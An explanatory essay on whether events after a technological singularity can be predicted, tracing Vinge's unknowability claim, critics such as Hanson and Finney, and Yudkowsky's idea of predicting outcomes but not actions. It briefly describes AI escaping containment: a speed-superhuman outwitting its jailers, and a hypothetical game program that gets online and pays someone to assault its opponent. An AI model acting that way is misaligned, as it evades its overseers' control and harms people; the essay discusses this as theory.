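# Can anyone predict what happens after a technological singularity?

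## What the singularity claim says, and what "unpredictable" can mean

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive technological and social change. This could be the intelligence of a machine, a network of machines and their users, or people with biologically or electronically enhanced brains. Most accounts end in a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In many, it arises through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones, faster and faster. Writers on the singularity often add that people living before it can forecast little or nothing of what follows. A date beyond which a given observer can forecast little or nothing is called a prediction horizon, and writers have disputed since the 1990s whether a singularity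 would be one.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before it was linked to artificial minds. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. He wrote that it seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. The sentence is Ulam's summary, not a direct quotation of von Neumann, and it does not concern artificial minds. Ulam also described von Neumann's record as a forecaster. Most of his guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War, and about military events during it, proved right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too purely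 rational a view of history.

The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in 1965. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage in which he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the wrong date doesn't refute his argument. A bigger problem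 is that the quoted passage doesn't establish whether the process would speed up or slow to a stop, which depends on how fast design work gets harder as designs get better.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he later described the piece as his first venture into print on the subject. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Ten years later he distinguished his use of the word from von Neumann's, which seemed to refer to ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity.

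Vinge later gave a milder account of why he chose the word "singularity". The slides for Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, describe a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing need become infinite. For example, the graph of the absolute value of x has a sharp corner at zero, but all its values are finite. From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly, so that what lies beyond is "less knowable" than what came before. This is a much weaker claim than "beyond our understanding", and much of the later disagreement depends on which of the two a writer means.

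### Several claims under one word

In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the word "singularity" covered at least three distinct claims. He was commenting on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, organized by the economist Robin Hanson. Bostrom called the claims Verticality (change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (minds far beyond ours come into being) and Unpredictability (nobody beforehand can know what the world will be like afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and Unpredictability failed, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. He thought the question purely verbal, but worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

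In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and literally infinite progress, which few if any people believe in. He credited Bostrom with first noticing that most of them fall into three main groups.

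Simple models show that one of these claims can be true without another. Superintelligence, for example, does not need Verticality. In a model that Sandberg built on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. The machines pass the humans at t = (X − a)/b without any acceleration. People may still be surprised, because they notice differences near the human level much better than differences far below it. Sandberg therefore lets the apparent intelligence of machines grow as e^(a+bt). If b is such that the apparent level doubles every year, at least half of the apparent rise to human level happens in the final year. Someone who tracked only apparent intelligence would be surprised, even though extending the straight line would have predicted when machines passed humans.

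Verticality does not require Superintelligence either. Sandberg also discusses an equation from growth economics in which knowledge X increases at the rate X′ = gX^φ. If φ = 1, growth is exponential and knowledge is finite at every date. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if φ = 2, g = 0.02 per year and X starts at 1, then X(t) = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which is 2 after 25 years, 10 after 45 and infinite after 50. The equation includes no superhuman mind. It also involves no Unpredictability, since anyone who knows g, φ and the starting level can compute X for every year before the fiftieth. Sandberg does not take the infinity literally, because such a model may fit growth well for a while and then stop applying.

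Machines could also think ever faster without becoming more intelligent. The philosopher Chalmers (2016) quotes an argument by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience them. Once machines of human ability do the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and considers it logically independent of an intelligence explosion.

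Unpredictability can arise without machines. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" in nature and in human life, such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside or a spark that kindles a forest. Maxwell wrote that prediction becomes impossible when an imperceptible deviation determines which of two valleys the rock will roll into.

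Yudkowsky (2007) sorted singularity thinkers into schools, which a summary on the discussion site LessWrong lists as accelerating change (the inventor Ray Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI cannot also hold that this arrival makes such forecasts impossible.

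By 1998 Sandberg had drawn his own distinction between three senses of "singularity", which the writer Damien Broderick reported in Hanson's discussion. In the transcension, people augment themselves or copy their minds into computers and become something more than human, wholly different and unknowable. The inflexion point is the moment when progress reaches its fastest rate and begins to slow. The prediction horizon is the date after which things are too strange for us to predict or understand much.

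The inflexion point is an odd fit with the other two. Sandberg's 2009 paper models it with the equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the upper limit on knowledge. Growth is fastest when X is half of K and slows after that. The years before this kind of singularity might well be the hardest to forecast. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, which Sandberg maintained, gives this meaning alongside the usual one, change too fast to imagine, and states that the term has no clear definition.

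### What there is to predict

A novice playing a chess master can predict some things about her much better than others.

A weaker chess player cannot reliably predict a stronger player's next move. If he could, he could play as well as she does by making the moves he expected of her. More generally, Vinge's principle holds that you cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, because if you could, you would be as intelligent yourself. But the weaker player can still narrow down the possibilities. For example, the rules allow White only twenty opening moves, and he can list them.

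He can predict, almost certainly, that she will win. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer is less sure of a smarter agent's next action but surer of the result. The prediction depends on knowing her goal, and it will be wrong if she has decided to let a discouraged beginner win.

He would find it harder to judge her ability than to predict the result. A club champion and a world champion would both beat him every time, so he learns almost nothing about her strength by losing. To find out, he would have to watch her play stronger opponents.

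Predicting when superintelligence will arrive is a separate problem from predicting what it will do. A chess novice can learn from the tournament calendar when a master will visit the club, without understanding any chess. Forecasts of superintelligence's arrival have similarly relied mostly on hardware trends, not insight into minds. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the pace of computer hardware and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in the same essay he described an opaque wall across the future. These claims are consistent, since someone could know roughly when superintelligence will arrive without knowing anything about what happens afterwards.

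A correct forecast that a smarter agent will get what it wants leaves open nearly everything about what the world will look like afterwards. The novice expects to be checkmated, but he can't say which pieces will be left on the board or where, because an enormous number of positions are checkmates. He knows even less about the club a year later, such as whether his opponent will have stayed to teach or whether the members will have lost interest in playing one another.

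How much anyone can foresee also depends on who is predicting. A grandmaster watching the same game would anticipate many of the moves that baffle the novice. In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) replied to a correspondent who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. On that definition, Bostrom wrote, the singularity would not happen for him if he found some meaningful prediction to make about the future of intelligence, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely. He proposed keeping "singularity" for the explosion and calling the limit of prediction "the horizon".

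Prediction is also a matter of degree. In Hanson's discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that calling an event predictable means we do not give all possible futures equal probability. By that test, the novice predicts something if he thinks one reply is more likely than another, even if he would not bet much on it.

### Ways of not knowing

Uncertainty comes in different depths, even about a single item such as the result of the game.

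First-order uncertainty means having a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, but not knowing which will occur. For example, the novice gives the master a 97 per cent chance of winning, a draw 2 per cent and himself 1 per cent.

Higher-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, or about which model of the situation is right. The novice has only a stranger's word that his opponent is a master, and if the stranger was joking, 97 per cent is far too high an estimate of her chance of winning. He may therefore prefer to say that her chance is between 50 and 97 per cent. Degrees of belief given as a range instead of a single number are called imprecise credences.

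Unawareness means failing to list some possible outcomes, so that they receive no probability. For example, a chess novice may never have heard of capturing en passant, the rule that lets a pawn take an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it. He therefore gives no probability to the move that costs him a pawn.

All of these can occur at once in technological convergence, where separate technologies speed up and enable one another. The usual examples are nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules), biotechnology and AI. A forecaster may have reasonable probability estimates for each technology alone, distrust her estimates for the combinations, and not have considered some product of two of them.

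Unpredictability in Bostrom's sense goes further than any of this. As he read it, the claim is that we cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, however much we study beforehand. That is much stronger than saying we don't know now, since present ignorance can often be fixed, as when a chess novice learns the en passant rule from a rulebook in five minutes.

### Four answers

Writers who have asked how much an observer can foresee past a singularity have come to four main views.

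On the first view, which Vinge made famous, the future beyond the singularity is unknowable, and humans would be less like a novice at chess than like a goldfish beside the board.

A second view is that anyone who knows a smarter agent's goal can predict the outcome without predicting the agent's actions, just as a novice can predict that he will lose to an expert.

Others reason from the new minds' values, competition among them, and physical law. Many also use instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival.

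The last view, held by Hanson among others, is that there is no sharp horizon, and that events after a singularity would be harder to predict the further off they are, much as future events are now.

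## The view that the future becomes unknowable

Vinge's case for an unknowable future goes back to a story that an editor rejected. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero, according to Wikipedia's article on the story, is a chimpanzee surgically given human-equivalent intelligence. The obvious sequel was a story about a human whose intelligence the same treatment had raised by as much. Vinge later recalled that when he tried something of this kind, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can invent a clever chimpanzee because the author is cleverer still. He can make an amplified human seem to think quickly by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once, but he can't give the character thoughts that he couldn't have himself.

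By 1993 Vinge thought that all serious science fiction was in this position. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had once been able to place the incomprehensible millions of years away. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was close. Even an interplanetary empire now seemed a matter for beings beyond us, where once only a galactic one might have. Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or a day after the singularity, and he compared it to the rise of humankind among the animals.

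However, a story about an amplified human has to include her thoughts, while a forecast might need only her effect on the price of steel. Campbell's verdict is good evidence that nobody can write such a person's thoughts, but much weaker evidence that nobody can say anything about the world she would make.

Vinge claimed for a long time that nobody could know what happens after the singularity. Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, quoted him as saying that things are "completely unknowable" beyond it. After retiring from San Diego State University, Vinge told another interviewer, Blaschke, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". He became known for a comparison with a goldfish. Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, published a 2008 conversation in which Vinge remarked that a goldfish could not understand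 what the two of them were doing that afternoon. He added that he was probably more firmly convinced than most people that nobody could see past the "event horizon".

### Why he expected minds unlike ours

Vinge's main reason was that a superhuman mind might think differently from people, not just faster. He used the name "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through about 19,000 years in one of our weeks. It could probably outwit anyone who tried to keep it locked up, but it would still think the kinds of thoughts people have. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, and he illustrated the difference with a dog's mind. Running a million times faster, it would live through a thousand years in about nine hours, but Vinge doubted that it would gain any human insight. In the version of the essay he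 gave to a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different.

Vinge did describe some features of strong superhumanity. He expected the new minds to communicate at variable bandwidth, meaning that they could exchange information faster or slower, sometimes far faster than people can through speech or writing. If two minds share nearly everything they think, it becomes hard to say why they count as separate minds. He also expected such minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem they are working on.

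Most of what we know about predicting people assumes that each person remains a single individual. Suppose a mind makes a promise and then splits into a thousand copies, half of which merge with a rival who opposed the promise. It's unclear who now owes what to whom, or how self-interest, punishment and reputation would apply. Vinge thought our ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds that can communicate only in limited ways, so he expected the new era to be strange even if it turned out well.

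A person who grew into such a mind would face the same difficulty. Vinge told Kelly that a version of you a million or a billion times bigger would resemble you about as much as you resemble the fertilized egg you came from. Vinge said this began to sound like death, and Kelly replied that it sounded like birth.

Vinge went furthest in describing the world after a singularity in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his reply to critics two years later. He looked for models of minds with loose boundaries and found two. Bacteria pass genes to one another across an immense range of types, so the solutions of bacteria that lose out in competition stay in circulation. Corporations also compete, but few people die when one fails, much of its knowledge survives, and corporations can merge, split and change size. He then imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. These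 would join into very large organisms to work on hard problems, then break up into smaller souls, perhaps of merely human size.

He offered this as one possible "flavor of unknowability", but it is also a fairly detailed conjecture about how the new minds would compete and organise themselves. He reached it by reasoning from two things that people understand rather well, which he could not have done if he took "completely unknowable" literally.

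### The argument laid out

Vinge did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes to something like this:

1. People will create, or become, minds of strongly superhuman intelligence.
2. Those minds will then drive events.
3. They will be about as far above us as we are above the animals.
4. The further one mind lies below another in intelligence, the less it can understand the other, and at a distance like that between a goldfish and a person it understands nothing.
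5. Nobody can foresee events without understanding the minds that drive them.

Therefore people living before the change can foresee nothing of what comes after it.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the further a mind is from ours, the less we can understand it. Without that premise, we could not use the size of the gap between us and the new minds to infer what we can know about them. This is also the premise that Vinge's critics disputed. He noticed that people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's, whereas in the 1998 discussion the most common objection was to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. The link between understanding and foresight can be challenged too, since a chess novice can foresee his defeat without understanding the moves that bring it about.

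The premise that people could not understand much greater minds rests on comparisons between people and animals. In every comparison, the lesser mind belongs to a creature without language, so the comparisons fit two different patterns. Understanding might shrink steadily as the gap between minds widens, in which case we would understand a sufficiently superior mind as little as a goldfish understands us. Or there might be a threshold, so that creatures lacking some particular ability understand almost nothing of other minds, while creatures that have it can understand a great deal, even about minds much better than their own. Only a comparison between a human-level mind and a greater one could distinguish these patterns, and Vinge had none.

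### Hanson: a goldfish cannot think in the abstract

Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. In his own comment, Hanson argued for a threshold.

He denied that minds form a single ranking in which each is unable to understand those well above it. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Animals have impressive particular skills but very little ability to abstract from their experience or to communicate it, whereas humans have general language. On this account, a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems unable to understand anything in the abstract,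 a limitation humans would not have when trying to understand a superhuman mind. Whether one mind can grasp the general nature of another would depend mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds.

Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, pointed out that sciences such as psychology, neuroscience and AI already study minds. Using their concepts, we can imagine what he called a zoo of possible minds, work out the strengths and weaknesses of each, and ask which ones various kinds of selection would favour. Anyone who believes that superintelligence will be incomprehensible has to hold that the world will start producing creatures outside this zoo long before the zoo is full, and that those creatures will be the important ones. Vinge's claim requires this, and the examples of the dog and the goldfish give little reason to believe it.

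The Church–Turing thesis holds that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any machine can. Damien Sullivan, whose message Hanson was answering, suspected that people who expect an incomprehensible AI rely on this thesis and then imagine the AI doing something no such computer could do. If the AI is a program, a person with enough paper could in principle work through every step.

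A person with enough time could follow a machine's computation step by step, but that helps a forecaster very little. At one step per second, it would take about 32 million years to follow a single second of a machine that performs a million billion steps per second. Even a person who had checked each step might not know what the computation was for, just as one can check every line of a long proof and miss the point of it. Hanson wrote that "given enough of us and enough time" people can understand just about anything important, and he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him. Allowing enough time may be fair when the goal is to understand a mind, but a prediction has to be ready before the event.

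Understanding something once someone explains it is also easier than predicting it. Hanson granted that the best account of the most successful new minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not learn or develop those concepts. A Roman engineer could probably have learned how a radio works from a patient teacher in a few years, but no Roman predicted radio. Hanson's best answer to this is his example of quantum computers, which people had learned a great deal about after a few years of serious thought, when the machines hardly existed. Quantum computers were easier to reason about than a superhuman mind, though, because people already had the physical theory that such machines would obey.

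Hanson's argument defeats the goldfish comparison as Vinge used it. The goldfish is ignorant for a reason that does not apply to us, so its ignorance is no evidence that we would be equally ignorant. But the argument leaves open how much a mind with general understanding could work out in advance. We can know what kind of thing a mind is and still be wrong about what it will do, just as we can with a hostile army.

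### Finney: insects predict what matters to insects

Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, accepted the comparison with lower animals and asked what it implies. In one version, we could no more understand posthumans (minds far beyond the human) than an insect can understand human society (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything and may be closer to robots programmed by evolution. So an insect's failure to understand people cannot show that creatures capable of understanding would fail to understand something much greater than themselves.

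For the analogy, Finney credited insects with a model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its instincts must contain some true information about itself and its surroundings. The fair test is then whether this model also works for people, and Finney thought it worked reasonably well. Butterflies keep away from large animals, which is the right policy because people sometimes try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long lived closely with humans, often at our expense. None of these insects can predict a parliament or a symphony, but their models work for simpler things. Finney concluded that we might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

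This shows that some prediction can remain possible despite a great difference in intelligence, without assuming, as Hanson does, that human language is special. The butterfly's case is more impressive because a rule of avoiding large moving things would protect it from any large animal. The rule could therefore work on people without having been adapted to them, and an equally general rule might help us too.

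The insects' success is less reassuring than it looks, however. Finney's examples are all surviving species, so they leave out the ones people have wiped out. A population of cockroaches can do well while most of its members die, because the survivors breed so fast, but that is little comfort to people, who care about their own lives. Insects also cannot anticipate much of what people do to them. A butterfly that flees from every hand gets no warning when a farmer drains the marsh where it feeds.

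In his talk with Orban, Vinge also used the animal comparison to show how predictions can fail. Even Old Stone Age hunters must have seemed to the animals around them to adapt unnaturally quickly, since people could invent a new way of hunting far faster than natural selection could produce one. An animal with a good model of its old predators was then relying on an outdated model. So Finney is right that some predictions hold across a large gap in intelligence, but they are most likely to fail where the more intelligent creature does something that nothing has done before.

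### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his written reply to Hanson, Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against the idea that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in some general way. He listed points that gave him an intuition against it, but conceded that several depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on analogies with distributed computer systems. He defended a mild form of the unknowability claim as "still very credible", in which progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

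He also told Hanson that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed picture more plausible. The self-aware part of us is probably a small portion of what goes on in our heads, and we rely on faculties such as creativity that work outside it. A superhuman might have the same design on a larger scale, with a vast number of unconscious processes feeding into an agent at the top that was not much deeper than a person. To us it would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. We could perhaps talk to it and follow its stated reasons without having access to the processing that produced them.

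Something like this may exist already. In the exchange involving Finney and colleagues, Sullivan argued that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or the program Excel, and that the head of a large company bases decisions on more processing than any one mind could do. He thought that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity had already happened or was under way. The 747 and Excel support Vinge's mild claim, because individuals understand them less well than they once understood a plough. But the mild claim implies little about prediction, since passengers who couldn't explain a 747 still know roughly when it will land.

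On 7 September 1998 Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that "qualitatively less understandable" was hard to object to. He then criticized Vinge's dates and the speed of the change instead. Nine days later he gave up trying to hold a focused debate. By then he thought Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when we get superhumans.

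The mild version of this view, that ordinary people would find a superhuman world harder to understand than today's, could turn out false. Superhuman minds might explain their inventions so well that people followed them more easily than they follow today's. But the mild claim is about degree, so it justifies wider margins of error on forecasts but not a refusal to make them. Bostrom and Nielsen both thought that some things about a superhuman world were predictable, and they could accept this claim without changing their minds.

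Vinge's other opinions shifted in the same direction. In 1995 he told Kelly that the singularity might explain why we see no other civilisations, because advanced ones become too weird for anyone to interact with. In 1998 he wrote that intelligence destroying itself would be a better explanation. He still enjoyed speculating about superhumans, though he joked that he had no business doing it. He recalled suggesting, either in his own voice or through a character, that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. He agreed that Nielsen had found good examples of clear goals that are not attainable, but the suggestion is still a sweeping prediction about a world he called unknowable.

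Even so, he kept the strong wording in public. According to Brand's summary in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he said in a later talk that he still expected a transformation so profound that its other side is unknowable, and in 2008 he was still using the goldfish comparison. But he told Orban that the point might be moot if the change took years and people became more intelligent as it went on. He remembered a 1982 conference at Carnegie Mellon where the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity". Moravec expected to "ride that curve" himself, and thought the transition would be smooth and perfectly clear to anyone who did. If Moravec was right, there need not be a moment when the future becomes unknowable to everyone. Those who kept pace would understand each stage as they reached it, though that would not help anyone who wanted to know about the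 later stages in advance.

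## The view that results can be predicted when actions cannot

A more hopeful view also starts from Campbell's rejection letter to Vinge. Vinge's account of the letter opens *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a reference website for which Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. On this view, nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, but we can still know something about what will happen. Its supporters can accept most of Vinge's argument and reject only the last premise, that nobody can foresee events without understanding the minds that drive them.

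In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explained the view with a puzzle about Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Yudkowsky believed that Kasparov was a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he called Mr G, but he played too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, which would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov was better therefore seems to have no content.

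He predicts how the game will end by giving more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won than to draws or wins for Mr G. This prediction is vague, because it covers a vast number of positions, but a win for Mr G would count against it.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction, you can't predict whether she will turn left, turn right or go straight on. But you are confident that you will reach the airport, and you would be just as confident if she lived on the other side of the city.

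Most forecasts work differently. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and calculating forward step by step. Simpler problems sometimes have a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and flips over once a minute, you can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each flip. But the same shortcut also gives the face at any minute in between, such as the thirty-seventh. The airport forecast gives the end of the journey but none of the turns, and you can make it without knowing where the journey began. You need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

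### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the principle to domains so complicated that perfect play is impossible. Sullivan points out that a person could follow a program's steps on paper, so the principle must also be limited to predictions made without a machine's help and within a reasonable time.

The standard example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, which beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it searched possible continuations for the ones best for its own side, so they could be sure that it would try to win.

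An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, and the 1997 match was tied before the last game. The programmers were right both times that the program would try to win, but to predict the result they also needed to know how strong it was relative to Kasparov.

When one player is much stronger, an observer can be far surer of the result than of the moves. Suppose you can guess each of Deep Blue's chess moves correctly half the time. If your guesses are independent, your chance of guessing all forty of its moves in a 40-move game is about 1 in a trillion, but you may still be 99 per cent sure that it will beat you.

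Your confidence about the result doesn't come from your forecasts of the moves. RandomBlue, an imaginary player described on Arbital, shows this. In every position, you write down a probability for each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. For example, if there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, you give each 5 per cent, and RandomBlue in effect rolls a twenty-sided die.

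Your forecasts of the next move are now identical for Deep Blue and for a player that chooses moves by rolling dice. They are also equally well calibrated, meaning that events to which you give a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the dice player.

RandomBlue does badly because it can turn your uncertainty about Deep Blue's moves into mistakes. Suppose you can never rule out a losing blunder, so you assign such moves a 5 per cent probability in each position. Over forty moves, RandomBlue has about an 87 per cent chance of making at least one. Deep Blue may make none, because the 5 per cent reflected your ignorance of chess, not how often the program blunders.

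Yudkowsky had used a randomized Kasparov in the same way in a 2008 post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, and some readers thought he was making calibration too easy. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. Someone who always gives heads a 50 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the events to which he gives 50 per cent happen, but he has missed that the coin almost always lands heads. The readers were right that calibration proves little, but the comparison with RandomBlue requires only that you make the same forecasts for both players, even if those forecasts are poor.

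The contrast between Deep Blue and RandomBlue gets weaker as the forecaster gets better at chess, because better forecasts would make the random player stronger. One reader imagined building a player from Kasparov's own probabilities, and expected it to crush ordinary players. If a forecaster could play chess perfectly and gave 100 per cent to the right move in every position, the random player would play perfectly too.

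### What a surprising move means

Suppose you give 60 per cent to an obvious capture and 1 per cent to a move that leaves the queen where you can take it. A surprising move like the second is bad news against Deep Blue but good news against RandomBlue. The forecast has to be uneven, because if you give every move 5 per cent, no move can surprise you more than another.

If Deep Blue leaves its queen there instead of making the capture you thought was best, it has compared the two moves and rated the queen move higher. It has probably found something in that move that you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner.

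If RandomBlue leaves its queen there, it has randomly picked a move that you rightly thought was bad. You can take the queen and expect to win sooner.

You therefore learn little from a surprising move unless you know what kind of player made it. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that you can't predict the moves of a player who chooses them at random either, and the more they surprise you, the surer you become that you will win. People who find a machine's behaviour baffling can't conclude from this alone that it is cleverer than they are.

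### Why the observer must be unable to work everything out

You can make the same forecast of every move for two players and opposite forecasts of the result, as a newspaper chess puzzle shows. According to the caption, White can give checkmate in one move. White has 20 legal moves, only one of them gives checkmate, and a beginner solving the puzzle has not yet found it.

The forecaster gives each move a 5 per cent chance, whether a grandmaster or RandomBlue is to play. But he is certain that the grandmaster will give checkmate, and gives RandomBlue only a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If he then tries the moves one by one, he will find the one that gives checkmate and raise his forecast that the grandmaster will play it from 5 to 100 per cent. A RandomBlue built from his new forecasts would give checkmate too, so the two players differed only while he had not tried the moves.

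The same reasoning applies to a whole game, on a far larger scale. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves at each of forty turns, there are about 10^52 possible sequences of its moves, not counting your replies. If you could examine every complete game, you could add up the probabilities of those Deep Blue wins to get the chance of winning that your move forecasts imply. The total would be the same for RandomBlue, because the move forecasts are the same. You would then see that a 99 per cent chance of winning is inconsistent with your 5 per cent for each move, and you would have to change one or the other.

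Nobody can do this calculation, so people can hold both beliefs without noticing a conflict. They lack logical omniscience, which is knowledge of everything that follows from what one already believes. Vingean uncertainty is possible only for an observer who lacks logical omniscience. A logically omniscient observer who knew Deep Blue's program would know its moves.

Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, and readers of *Expected Creative Surprises* disagreed about what a limited observer should do. One compared the weaker player to a trader who faces someone better informed and can protect himself only by refusing some bets, which he could do by holding imprecise credences. The reply was that such a person also refuses combinations of bets that are certain to make money, and that anyone who departs from the standard rules loses something, even if no real agent has the computing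 power to follow them. Neither side disputed that the weaker player should expect to lose the game.

### When the domain can be solved

Predicting the result without predicting the actions requires a known goal and an agent that is effective in the domain. The domain also has to be rich, or the actions would be predictable too.

*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to us if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search for all the best strategies, and if what we know of its rules doesn't let us easily show that some event can't happen. Chess meets the first condition. Noughts and crosses meets neither, so a person who knows the basic strategies can always draw against a superintelligence, and can foresee its move in the many positions where only one move avoids defeat. When a domain is not rich, Vinge's principle fails, but we can still predict the result.

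Predicting the result without predicting the moves works only if the players can't act outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio, gets onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent. The rules of the game are still simple, but they no longer describe everything the program can do. For this reason, *Rich domain* ranks noughts and crosses in the real world as richer than the purely logical game of Go.

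*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't sharply predict what it can and can't do there. Within the game, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but he is sure that it won't knock the board over. By Vinge's principle, an agent that performs better than any human in a rich domain must be uncontainable there.

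In a stronger form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't, so we would not recognise its solution even if we saw it. People in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

If a trustworthy visitor from our century had promised them a cool house, they could have predicted that the house would be cool, but not the power stations needed to run millions of air conditioners or the damage to the ozone layer from the gases that many of them used. Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict the result it is aiming at. The means may have other effects that matter more to everyone else, and we can't list these in advance if we can't imagine the means. This is unawareness in the sense defined earlier, and being confident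 about the result does not reduce it.

### When the agent is not effective

If the friend driving you to the airport moved to the city yesterday, she may want you to catch your flight just as much, but you can no longer be confident that you will. You can't predict her turns or where you will end up.

An agent can be unpredictable even when it is worse at a task than people are. An AI system may search among options that people find hard to think about, and so surprise them while doing less well than they would. Arbital's page on uncontainability suggests that most stories about AI systems doing surprising things can be understood this way.

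Even a superintelligence may have no advantage on some problems. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of a single peak in a flat landscape, where nothing shows which direction leads upwards. Guessing a long random password is like this if each wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. Even if we know that a superintelligence wants the password, we should not expect it to succeed by guessing.

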